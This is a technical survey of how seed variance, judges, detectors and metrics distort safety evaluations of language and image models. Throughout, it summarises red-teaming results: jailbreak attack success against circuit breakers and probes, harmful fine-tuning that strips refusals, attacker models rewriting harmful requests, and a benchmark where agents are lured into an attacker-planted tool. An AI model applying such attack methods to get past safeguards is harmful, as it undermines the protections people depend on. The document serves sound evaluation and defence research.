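Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found similar savings in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model. Together they had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. They set thresholds on separate validation data by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false refusals. Even when applied consistently, this rule can leave two methods with different false-refusal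 rates, so a fair comparison still needs the rates of both missed attacks and false refusals.

### An earlier ablation of data and loss

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) ablated the data and loss of a method that changes the language model itself. One loss trains the model's internal representations of harmful text to become unrelated to the original ones. Another keeps its representations of harmless text close to the originals.

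On Llama 3 8B, the full method had an average attack success rate of 2.5% across six types of attack. Removing some added harmful examples raised the rate to 5.8%. Removing examples of refusals from the data to be preserved lowered it to 0.6% but made the model less capable. Replacing the main loss with one that pushes representations towards random directions raised the rate to 9.7% at the same capability score.

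The ranking of the losses changed on Mistral 7B, where the chosen loss gave 7.0% and the random directions 6.1%. A third loss, which had failed to train on Llama, gave 2.8% but reduced the capability score from 7.5 to 7.1.

The results of these ablations don't include false refusal rates, although the full method raised the rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama. In a separate comparison with probes, Zou and colleagues set each method to refuse 6.2% of harmless requests. Attacks then succeeded 9.0% of the time against a linear probe, 6.8% against a small neural network and 3.1% against circuit breakers.

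Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later repeated one of the robustness tests in a stronger form, and every attack succeeded. The original ablation's ranking of losses and data might also change under stronger tests. The results of Cunningham and colleagues' probe ablations might change too, because they used stored attacks rather than attacks adapted to each version.

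## When one seed decides the ranking

Two safety methods can also swap ranks under the same attack when only the seed changes. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, sampling or both. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) found this reversal in their own results in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*.

Anyone who downloads an open language model can fine-tune it on harmful examples, and a little of this training can remove its refusals. Immunisation is extra training before release that slows such an attack. Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, adds several terms to ordinary safety training. One discourages weights from which a small training step on harmful examples would make much progress. The others make the curvature of the harmful loss very uneven, which slows gradient descent. An older method, RepNoise, is meant to erase harmful knowledge from the model's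 internal representations.

To test both methods, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned immunised versions of Llama 2 7B on harmful examples and then asked them 699 malicious questions. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a classifier flags. To save computation, they used one seed for the main comparison. They later repeated two of the attacks with two more seeds, one attack with 20 passes (epochs) through the harmful examples and the other with a higher learning rate.

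| Attack | Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

RepNoise looks much safer under both attacks on the first seed, but much worse on the other two. Every run used the same 699 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain this difference. Even a new set of 699 would give a standard error of at most 1.9 points.

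In the single-seed results, RepNoise's score fell from 13.02 to 9.63 when the attack's learning rate rose fivefold, then jumped to 54.51 when the rate doubled. A stronger attack should rarely do less damage, so the dip looks like chance.

### What three seeds can settle

Under the 20-epoch attack, BECON's mean is 32.33 − 25.55 = 6.78 points lower. The standard error of that difference is

√(14.84²/3 + 1.66²/3) = 8.6 points

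With so few runs, the standard deviations are poorly known, so the 95% interval needs a multiplier of about 4.2 (from Welch's t-test) instead of the usual 2. It extends from about −29 to +43 points. For the higher learning rate, the difference is −0.7 points, with an interval from about −50 to +49. Three seeds are enough to discredit a confident claim that RepNoise is safer, but not enough to show that BECON is safer.

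The intervals also assume roughly normal variation. RepNoise's scores may instead fall into two groups, one where the immunisation holds and one where it fails. It would then be more useful to estimate how often the immunisation holds, but one success in three runs is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

The choice of attacks to repeat favours BECON. Nguyen and colleagues describe the two they repeated as the settings where RepNoise had come out ahead, but their single-seed results include two more, at 50 epochs (43.35 against 50.21) and at a still higher learning rate (52.36 against 54.79). If an experimenter repeats only the runs in which one method did unusually well, that method will tend to do worse the second time, even if the two methods are equally good. A fair rerun would also include the settings where BECON led, which have still been run with only one seed.

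The evidence that RepNoise varies more is better. Its variance under the 20-epoch attack is 80 times BECON's, and a ratio that extreme would occur only about 2.5% of the time if both methods varied equally. Whether this matters depends on where the variation comes from. If it comes from the attack, an attacker can try several seeds and keep the most harmful model, so the highest scores matter, which are 44.35 for RepNoise and 27.47 for BECON. If it comes from immunisation, the developer can train several models and release the one that best resists test attacks.

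### Why more pictures can't replace training runs

Scores vary for several reasons, and each needs its own kind of repetition. Retraining with a new seed can change the initial values of new weights, the order of the examples and any noise added to them. Resampling from a trained model changes only the starting noise of each picture, or the random choice of tokens in an answer. A different set of prompts may be easier or harder. Suppose an experimenter trains k models and tests them all on the same n prompts, with m pictures per prompt. The variance of the average unsafe rate is then

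variance = T/k + P/n + Q/(k · n) + S/(k · n · m)

T is the variance between training runs, and P is the variance in difficulty between prompts. Q is the variance that arises because each trained model fails on somewhat different prompts, and S is the variance between pictures that one model makes from one prompt. More pictures per prompt shrink only the last term, and more prompts shrink the last three, but only more training runs shrink T/k.

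Friedrich and colleagues published figures from which T can be estimated. They retrained their model on filtered data and on unfiltered data (1.2% unsafe images), with five training seeds for each and five sampling seeds per model. The training seed accounted for 55% of the variance on the filtered data, a standard deviation of about 2 points, but only 6%, or about 0.2 points, on the unfiltered data. The probable copying error in their matrix makes these figures rough. A spread measured in one condition could not be used for the other, even though both conditions used the same kind of model.

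The table applies the formula to a model with an unsafe rate of 17% and a training standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each picture has its own prompt, so the last three terms combine into ordinary sampling error.

| Training runs | Pictures per run | Total pictures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.03 points |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.00 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.97 points |

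A hundred times as many pictures barely helps, while dividing the original 10,000 among five training runs halves the error.

The same distinction affects confidence intervals. Friedrich and colleagues give 95% intervals of 16.7% to 18.8% for the filtered data and 21.5% to 22.1% for the unfiltered data. The widths match the formula for 25 independent measurements, but there are five measurements from each of five trained models, and those from the same model share the random variation in its training. If we treat the five training runs as the independent units, the first interval widens to about 15% to 20.5% and the second hardly changes. The intervals still don't overlap, so the main conclusion holds.

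The formula leaves out tuning, the judge and the evaluation software because an experimenter usually fixes one choice of each. Adding seeds doesn't reduce the errors they cause. Tuning, for example, turns random variation into bias. If seven settings are equally good, the lowest of their scores will be on average 1.35 standard deviations below the true value. In the sweep of neighbour counts for SAGE, that would be 1.6 points, more than twice the largest difference between the four versions in the main ablation.

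### How far scores move by chance

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on two ordinary instruction datasets, five times each with different seeds. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B scored from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds after four epochs on the same data.

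The range from 0.73 to 0.82 includes variation from sampling, because the models' words were chosen partly at random. Sampling alone would give a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five such scores would typically span less than 5 points, so the training seed probably contributed too. But this was the widest of 20 ranges (two models, two datasets and five epochs), so a typical range was narrower.

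In the same experiment, fine-tuning had a larger and much more stable effect than temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Fine-tuning made the model more harmful in every case. For Llama, higher temperatures gave higher average scores, but the ranges overlapped so much that a single seed could have suggested the opposite.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured sampling variation without retraining. He collected 20 answers to each of 876 harmful requests, using four temperatures and five seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer disagreed with the majority label of all 20 in about 7.5% of cases. Compared only with the majority of the five seeds at the same temperature, a single answer disagreed in 1.3% of cases at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

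This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which prompts are dangerous. It matters less for an average unsafe rate, because misclassifications in opposite directions largely cancel out.

Temperature 0 doesn't remove all the variation either. At that setting, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of the prompts, probably because of rounding differences on the graphics processor. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts with five identical answers.

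Hardware affects results in other fields too. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same mathematics models on five computing clusters. Scores on a 30-question test varied by up to 8%, which is only two or three questions. Several published improvements in mathematical reasoning also fell within the variation between sampling seeds.

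### A seed that changes the order of a list

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) traces a seed effect to its cause in Agent Security Bench, a test in which an AI agent has ordinary software tools and one tool planted by an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent uses the planted tool. The benchmark's code stores the tool names in a Python set, whose order depends on a random number called the hash seed, so the seed determines where the planted tool appears in the agent's list.

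For Llama 3.1 8B, changing only this seed altered up to 17% of the 400 outcomes, but the attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because many changes cancelled out. In the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds happened to produce the same tool order, the outcome never differed.

The benchmark's developers had published 39 effects of three simple defences, each measured only once. Of these, 32 were no larger than 5 points, and the median was 2.75. The published evidence can't rule out chance for these effects. But Bounite and Iklassov tested different models, so their results don't show that any particular one was due to chance.

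Their formula also gives a typical error instead of the worst one. If two runs disagree on a share I of the n cases, and cases vary independently, the variance of one run's success rate is I/(2n). Llama 3.1 8B's runs disagreed on 14.2% of cases on average, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Across the seven agents, the actual variance under the hash seed averaged 1.7 times the prediction, because one seed reorders the tools in every case at once. With that correction, two single runs of Llama need to differ by about 5 points before the difference stands out from seed noise. Most of the other agents were less sensitive to the seed, so their threshold would be lower.

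Fixing the order makes the runs repeatable but can still bias the result. In this benchmark, the planted tools have names that begin with capital letters, so an alphabetical sort puts them first. With that order, 193 of the 400 attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 118 when the order was reversed. An experimenter who always sorted the list would never notice this 19-percentage-point difference.

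### Pairing runs by their random choices

Experimenters can remove some of this noise by giving both versions of a system the same random choices. For two scores A and B,

variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 · covariance(A, B)

The covariance is large when both versions tend to fail on the same prompts and starting noise. *I2P* supplies a seed with each prompt, and *CE-SDWV* (2025), a study of concept erasure, sets these seeds before sampling to keep the starting noise consistent.

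Take an invented test with 1,000 prompts, where the unsafe rate is 20% without some part of the module and 17% with it. If the pictures start from unrelated noise, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 1.7 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose both versions start from the same noise, and adding the part repairs 50 pictures and breaks 20. The standard error is

√(50 + 20 − (50 − 20)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.8 points

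The same 3-point difference is now 3.6 standard errors.

Pairing helps most when the two versions make similar pictures. A module that changes the composition in the first few steps may leave the two pictures with little in common. Sharing the starting noise does not reduce T, because each version still comes from one training run. For an ablation that removes one loss, the experimenter can also pair the training runs by using the same initial weights and order of examples.

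Giving two very different methods the same seed number may not make the difference between them any less noisy. If we pair RepNoise and BECON by seed under the 20-epoch attack, the three differences have a standard deviation of 16.5 points, slightly more than the 14.9 expected if the runs were unrelated.

Bounite and Iklassov show how much a small effect can be clarified by pairing, which here means testing the defended and undefended agents with the same random keys. Their defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. In single runs, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate by 4.5 points on one hash seed and 1.8 on another. They then replaced the hash seed with random keys that set the tool order for each case. When the defended agent used six keys and the undefended agent used six others, the drop was 3.2 points. But the defended agent's keys were harder, since the undefended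 agent's rate was also 1.6 points higher under them. In a final test, planned in advance, both agents used the same eight new keys. The rate fell under every key, by 4.8 points on average. Eight changes in the same direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Gains larger than the seed spread

Some results hold despite seed variation. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models against each other. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get past the defender, which learns to refuse them. DACE rewards the attacker for varied strategies and keeps retraining the defender on earlier attacks. Yu and colleagues trained DACE and an older method, MAGIC, with three seeds each on Qwen 2.5 7B. The last column gives 95% intervals in percentage points, calculated from the individual runs.

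| Measure | MAGIC, mean ± standard deviation | DACE, mean ± standard deviation | Difference and interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailBreak | 19.7% ± 1.6 | 6.9% ± 0.7 | −12.8 (−16.1 to −9.6) |
| Toxic requests refused, OR-Bench | 97.5% ± 1.5 | 98.9% ± 0.4 | +1.4 (−2.1 to +4.9) |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 94.2% ± 0.5 | 94.1% ± 0.2 | 0.0 (−1.1 to +1.0) |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailBreak | 97.2% ± 0.4 | 99.4% ± 0.2 | +2.2 (+1.4 to +3.0) |

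The drop in successful attacks is far larger than the variation between seeds. On XSTest, Yu and colleagues correctly treat the difference in harmless requests answered as noise. On WildJailBreak, however, DACE answered more harmless requests in each of its three runs than MAGIC did in any run. Yu and colleagues don't mention this gain when they discuss seed noise. The gain in refusals on OR-Bench is uncertain.

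One of the three MAGIC runs is the original published run, but Yu and colleagues reproduced its scores to within 0.75 points. They repeated the training on only one base model, so the spread between runs on the other two is unknown.

The choice of judge matters much more here than the seed. All the figures in the table come from Qwen3Guard, the classifier that also supplied the training reward. When Yu and colleagues rescored a trained model from each method with GPT-4o, the success rates on WildJailBreak were 26.2% for MAGIC and 25.7% for DACE. The gap between the methods was 13 points under Qwen3Guard, half a point under GPT-4o and 21 points under a third judge, WildGuard. DACE kept an advantage on the other attack sets under GPT-4o, so the safety gain is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the judge, which running three seeds with the same judge would not have shown.

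### When one training run is enough

A developer who plans to release one particular model can measure its safety with more prompts and samples rather than more training runs, because retraining would produce a different model. A claim about the method, such as "this loss makes models safer", does require more training runs.

A module that needs no training has no training variance, so repeated sampling is enough to measure how much its results vary between runs. Kil and colleagues ran their tests on adversarial nudity prompts three times. On Ring-A-Bell, their module succeeded on 95.1% of prompts with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and Safe Latent Diffusion's Max preset on 57.9% with 4.8. One run would have been enough to rank these two, but not to rank the Max preset and SAFREE on UnlearnDiff, another prompt set, where they averaged 90.6% and 90.7% with standard deviations of 4.4 and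 3.0. All three runs used the same prompts, so these standard deviations don't include variation from the choice of prompts.

For trained modules, one run of each version can be enough if the gap is large and the spread is known. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations between training runs of the two versions. The gap then needs to exceed roughly

1.96 · √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

For the attacks on DACE and MAGIC, the gap of 12.8 points is well above this threshold, which is 3.3 points. The gap between RepNoise and BECON on the first seed of the 20-epoch attack was only 11.7 points, far below their threshold of 29. These thresholds are approximate because three runs give only a rough estimate of σ. The estimate should also come from the same method under similar conditions, since BECON's small spread would have been a very poor guide to RepNoise's.

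Interactions are harder to establish than main effects. In a two-by-two design where each of the four versions has standard deviation σ and k training runs, the standard error is σ/√k for a main effect and 2σ/√k for the interaction. Nguyen and colleagues used a two-by-two design to test BECON's two kinds of term on Llama 2 7B, in a setting where users fine-tune on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. The harmful score was 23.94 with neither, 20.13 with the curvature terms, 10.40 with the other term and 3.72 with both. The curvature terms lowered the score by 3.81 points on their own and by 6.68 when the other term was also used, an interaction of −2.87.

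Nguyen and colleagues call this synergy crucial, but each score is an average of only three runs. They measured a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for the curvature terms on another model in the same task. If all four versions vary that much, the interaction has a standard error of 1.7 points and could be due to chance. In a separate comparison, what appears to be the same version without the curvature terms scored 8.92 instead of 10.40, which would shrink the interaction to −1.39. The main effects are much less likely to be due to chance. Averaged over the two conditions, the curvature terms lower the score by about 5 points and the other term lowers it by about 15, each with a standard error of roughly 0.9.

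## When the measurements hide a regression

Running more seeds makes a score more precise, but the score still won't reflect damage it doesn't measure. The benefit of SafeCtrl's mask, for instance, appeared in FID but not in the nudity count. Some whole safety methods also look better or worse than they are because the usual tests miss a loss of utility or a detector misreads the images.

### Utility losses behind a good FID

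Yousaf and colleagues rescored eight earlier safety methods with TIFA, a benchmark that has a set of questions for each prompt. For "two yellow cups on a wooden table", the questions might cover the number of cups, their colour and the table's material. A vision-language model answers from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt. Two thirds of the questions are yes/no and the rest are multiple choice. Yousaf and colleagues used a newer answering model than the original benchmark did, so their scores aren't comparable with older ones.

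The table shows results for nudity erasure on Stable Diffusion v1.4. AdvUnlearn and STEREO search for adversarial inputs during training, while RECE and MACE edit the weights that link the prompt to the picture. SafeR-CLIP is a variant of SafeCLIP. GenEval, a second benchmark, checks whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and counts.

| Method | Unsafe rate | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | GenEval |
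|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| SLD-medium | 59.8% | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 |
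| SafeR-CLIP | 35.1% | 32.31 | 22.4 | 60.7 | 39.5 |
| SafeCLIP | 38.1% | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 39.1 |

DES slightly improves FID on ordinary pictures, but its TIFA score is 4.7 points lower than the unprotected model's, which Yousaf and colleagues report as a 6.2% loss. The score on food questions falls from 84.1 to 71.1. They report this as a 13.0% loss, but it is a loss of 13.0 points, or 15.5% in relative terms.

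AdvUnlearn has the lowest unsafe rate but loses 17.3% of the TIFA score. Its unsafe rate is only 0.6 points lower than that of DES, a difference about the size of the sampling error in these tests. A developer who chose AdvUnlearn for its unsafe rate would give up 8.5 TIFA points for a difference that may be due to sampling error.

Yousaf and colleagues say that CLIPScore, like FID, hides these losses, but their own results only partly support this. CLIPScore ranks the ten models in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.97. A one-point drop in CLIPScore corresponds to a drop of about four points in TIFA. So CLIPScore did detect the damage, but a fall from 26.5 to 25.5 is easy to dismiss. CLIPScore is less useful for small differences. The two single-loss versions of SAGE both score 26.2, although their TIFA scores differ by 1.5 points.

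CLIPScore may also miss damage to particular kinds of content. Yousaf and colleagues found that pictures from DES score about 0.30 in every TIFA category, including food. But they didn't compare these scores with the unprotected model's in the same categories, so they could have missed a drop in the food score.

One proposed explanation for the food result is that the embeddings contracted. Across the eleven categories, the correlation between the spread that DES preserved and the loss in TIFA is −0.86, and food prompts kept only 68% of their spread. This is suggestive, but eleven categories in one trained model can't show that contraction caused the loss. Results for single categories can also be noisy. For example, the score on shape questions rose from 58.0 to 66.7 with RECE, which is unlikely to be a benefit of erasing nudity.

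Most of the methods also reduce utility on GenEval, but their ranking is different. AdvUnlearn is 6.8 points below STEREO on TIFA and 7.5 points above it on GenEval. On colour, AdvUnlearn loses 15.3 points on TIFA but only 0.5 on GenEval, possibly because GenEval's colour prompts are simpler. Yousaf and colleagues left out two of GenEval's six tasks, on position and on matching attributes to objects, because the unprotected model almost always fails them. Those tasks couldn't have shown a regression, since the scores had almost no room to fall.

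### Why FID values don't carry over between papers

FID never uses the prompts. A model that drew dogs for cat prompts and cats for dog prompts could still have a perfect FID. This is how DES can have a better FID than the original model while getting more objects and attributes wrong.

The value also depends on the number of pictures. When an experimenter estimates FID's first term, the squared distance between the average features, from n₁ and n₂ random pictures, its expected value is

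‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁)/n₁ + Tr(C₂)/n₂

The last two terms are sampling error and are positive even if the two distributions are identical. A test with 10,000 generated images therefore tends to give a higher FID than one with 30,000.

FID also depends on the reference pictures. Yousaf and colleagues compared 10,000 generated pictures with real photographs, and Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, did the same with 30,000. Kil and colleagues used the original model's output as the reference, so even an improvement raises their FID. All three groups tested erasure of nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4.

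| Method | FID, Yousaf and colleagues | FID, Xiang and colleagues | FID, Kil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 17.23 | 14.0 | – |
| RECE | 17.51 | 14.5 | 10.33 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 15.4 | – |
| STEREO | 21.69 | 15.7 | – |
| MACE | 24.87 | 12.8 | – |
| ESD | – | 13.6 | 4.91 |
| SLD-medium | 21.85 | – | 12.26 |

Subtracting the unprotected model's FID doesn't make the papers comparable. MACE's FID is 7.6 points worse than the unprotected model's in the first column and 1.2 points better in the second. The two groups may have used different samplers, image processing or trained versions of MACE. CLIPScore is more consistent, dropping 2.7 points in one paper and 2.4 in the other.

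An ablation should use the same prompts, number of images, sampler and reference set for every FID value. Copying a baseline's FID from an earlier paper that used different settings can make a regression look like an improvement.

### When a missing person counts as safe

A nudity detector flags nothing in a picture of pure noise or one with no people. Kil and colleagues used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B as a four-way judge, which can catch such pictures. For nudity, it classifies each picture as showing a covered person, a partly exposed person, full nudity, or no person. The first two classes count as successes. The table gives its results for the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, along with NudeNet's results on the same pictures. SGF is a guidance method that Kil and colleagues ran on top of SAFREE.

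| Method | Success | Full nudity | No person | Flagged by NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 45.6% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 63.3% |
| RECE | 54.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% |
| SLD-max | 57.0% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 49.4% |
| SAFREE | 83.5% | 11.4% | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| SAFREE with SGF | 84.8% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| EBSG | 96.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 11.4% |

RECE produced no fully nude pictures, but 36 of its 79 pictures contained no person. NudeNet flags seven pictures each for RECE and SAFREE and nine for EBSG. RECE is therefore slightly safer than EBSG by NudeNet's count, but 42 points worse by the four-way judge's success rate.

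An operator who only wants to prevent nudity may accept a picture without a person, just as some systems return a black image. In an ablation, however, it is important to know whether a component removed the nudity or the whole person.

Kil and colleagues also provoked this failure deliberately by removing the cap on Safe Latent Diffusion's factor μ and raising the scale s on 60 sexual prompts. At a scale of 500, the share of pictures without a person was 33% with Weak's other settings, 47% with Medium's, 57% with Strong's and 85% with Max's. All the remaining pictures counted as successes, so none of the four versions produced full nudity, and a test that counted only that would have given them all a perfect score.

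The problem also occurs with self-harm prompts. The harm classifier Q16 flagged 13.3% of SLD-max's pictures, fewer than for any other method, but the four-way judge counted 5.0% of the same pictures as successes, the lowest rate in the main comparison. When SLD-max suppressed all seven harm categories at once, 70.0% of its self-harm pictures showed nothing relevant.

The four-way judge can also miss a regression. For nudity, it labels a picture relevant if it contains a person, whatever else the prompt asked for, so a module that drew the same clothed person every time would have a success rate of 100%. The success rate also counts partial exposure as a success, including topless people who are otherwise clothed, so it isn't the share of pictures without nudity.

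### How well the judge agrees with people

Kil and colleagues asked 20 people to classify 400 pictures from eight categories. They kept the 328 pictures with at least three votes and compared the majority label with the judge's label. The labels matched for 82.6% of these pictures when "safe" and "partly harmful" counted as one class, and for 62.2% when all four classes were separate.

The first figure applies to the success rate, which merges the same two classes. Given how often people and the judge used each class, they would agree about 41% of the time by chance. Agreement was highest for sexual content, at 93.0%, and lowest for harassment, at 70.0%.

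| Class | Judge's labels | People's labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or partly harmful | 164 | 211 | 160 |
| Fully harmful | 85 | 34 | 32 |
| Not relevant | 79 | 83 | 79 |

The judge is stricter than people. It labeled nearly all the pictures that people considered fully harmful as such, but it also gave that label to 53 others, so it overstates the rate of full harm on these pictures by a factor of 2.5.

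This matters less for a comparison if the judge is equally strict with every method. The 400 pictures came from the unprotected model, SAFREE and EBSG in balanced numbers, but Kil and colleagues don't report agreement for each method. If one method produces more borderline pictures than another, the judge could exaggerate the difference between them.

### One detector, several unsafe rates

NudeNet gives each detected body part a confidence score, and the experimenter chooses the score above which a picture counts as unsafe. Xiang and colleagues use 0.45 when they apply NudeNet alone and 0.70 when they combine it with other evidence. Choi and colleagues use 0.6, and Kil and colleagues use 0.8.

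Changing the threshold can reverse a ranking. Suppose version A of a module produces 10 pictures with a score of 0.9, version B produces 25 with a score of 0.5, and all other pictures score near zero. With a threshold of 0.45, A has 10 unsafe pictures and B has 25, so A looks safer. With a threshold of 0.6, A still has 10 but B has none, so B looks safer.

Results also depend on which body parts count as unsafe. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a common list that includes exposed male chests, but Xiang and colleagues exclude male chests from their stricter protocol. A picture of a man in swimming trunks can therefore count as unsafe in one paper and safe in another.

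The stricter protocol counts a picture as unsafe only if explicit anatomy is recognisable. It uses LlavaGuard, a vision-language safety model, to score whether such anatomy is visible and whether the whole composition is nude. Both scores must pass a threshold. In addition, either the anatomy score must be very high or NudeNet's score must be at least 0.70.

Xiang and colleagues applied both measures to their own method, VisualErase, which trains the model to turn pictures with the concept into edited versions without it. Under the adversarial attack UDA, NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 flagged 36 of 118 cases, and the stricter protocol flagged none. Their examples of false alarms include male torsos, armour, puppets and blurred patches.

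Xiang and colleagues calibrated the protocol on 83 pictures with clear labels. It found 15 of the 19 unsafe ones and raised no false alarms on the other 64. That result is compatible with a true recall of about 54% to 94%, and the measured recall may be optimistic because they chose the thresholds on the same 83 pictures. If the protocol misses about a fifth of unsafe pictures at random, it would miss two in a row only about 4% of the time, so the 36 flagged cases probably include at most one or two real ones. But the misses may not be random, because VisualErase sometimes draws a censor's blur over the body and the protocol deliberately counts strong blur as success.

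The ranking depends on the measure. The table gives success rates for UDA and for TINA+, an attack that tries to recover the concept without text. SalUn is an older erasure method.

| Method | UDA, NudeNet | UDA, stricter | TINA+, NudeNet | TINA+, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 100.0% | 39.8% | 100.0% | 42.4% |
| SalUn | 13.4% | 0.0% | 73.7% | 47.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 44.9% |
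| STEREO | 25.4% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% | 0.0% |

Under UDA, VisualErase is the worst of the four erasure methods when measured by NudeNet but tied for best under the stricter protocol. Its advantage under TINA+ is large by both measures. The UDA percentages for SalUn and AdvUnlearn fit a test with 142 cases, not 118, so Xiang and colleagues may not have tested every method on the same prompts.

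### Errors that differ between versions

Liu and colleagues found the opposite problem with NudeNet. They tested it on Stable Diffusion images, half of them generated from prompts for nudity. It detected only 56.9% of the nude images, though 99.6% of its detections were correct. Q16 detected only 5.8% of the nude images. The two detection rates may somewhat understate true recall, because the labels seem to follow the prompts, and Stable Diffusion may sometimes have drawn a clothed person when asked for a nude one.

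These figures imply that NudeNet flagged about 0.24% of the harmless pictures. If the stricter protocol is accurate for VisualErase, NudeNet flagged 30.5% of the harmless cases there, over a hundred times the rate. Different thresholds may explain part of this gap. Another likely reason is that the audit's harmless pictures came from harmless prompts, whereas an erased model given a prompt for nudity tends to produce near misses, such as covered bodies, skin-coloured shapes and blur. A detector that works well on ordinary pictures can therefore fail on the pictures that a safety module produces.

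Liu and colleagues trained a replacement classifier that detected nudity in generated pictures with 99.2% accuracy. But the test pictures also came from the original model, so the classifier may be less accurate on the output of erased models.

A simple formula shows when detector errors distort a comparison. Let p be the true unsafe rate, FNR the share of unsafe pictures that the detector misses, and FPR the share of safe pictures that it flags. Then

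measured rate = p · (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) · FPR

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compared the combined labels of NudeNet and LlavaGuard with the majority vote of three people on 250 pictures. On average, the combination missed 11% of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. With these error rates, a perfectly safe model would have a measured unsafe rate of 10%, and a model with a true unsafe rate of 20% would have a measured rate of 25.8%.

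If the error rates are the same for two versions of a module, the measured difference is 1 − FNR − FPR times the true one, here 0.79 times, so it shrinks but keeps its direction. The ranking can reverse only if the error rates differ between versions. For example, a version with 5% unsafe pictures would have a measured rate of 3.1% under the error rates from Liu and colleagues' audit, while a version with no unsafe pictures would have a measured rate of 30.5% under VisualErase's apparent false-positive rate.

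An experimenter can check for this by having people label a random sample of pictures from each version without knowing which version produced each one. The sample should include pictures that the detector passed, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but no misses.

### Damage to related concepts

Standard tests generate pictures from everyday captions, few of which are closely related to the erased concept. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark that tests for damage to related concepts. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 groups, such as vehicles and furniture. Each object appears in 64 prompts with different combinations of size, colour and material, from "car" to "small red wooden car".

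A model that has had "car" erased should no longer draw red cars but should still draw buses. Saha and colleagues generated four pictures per prompt and used CLIP to check whether they showed the requested concept. UCE and SPM are two more erasure methods.

| Method | Erased concepts still present | Other concepts present |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
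| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

Every method lost at least 25 points on concepts it should have preserved, and the losses were greatest for concepts close to the erased one. When Saha and colleagues repeated the test with each of three vision-language models as the checker, RECE still erased the most and UCE still preserved the most.

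These losses are much larger than those on TIFA, where RECE lost only 1.5 points. Both the tests and the erased concepts differ. Everyday objects are probably more closely tied to ordinary prompts than nudity is. A method's results on nudity may therefore be a poor guide to how much damage it would do when erasing a concept such as weapons, which share many features with tools and kitchen knives.

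After Saha and colleagues erased a broad concept such as "vehicle", prompts for its members still produced images of them in more than 80% of cases across six such concepts. A test that used only the word "vehicle" would not have detected this.

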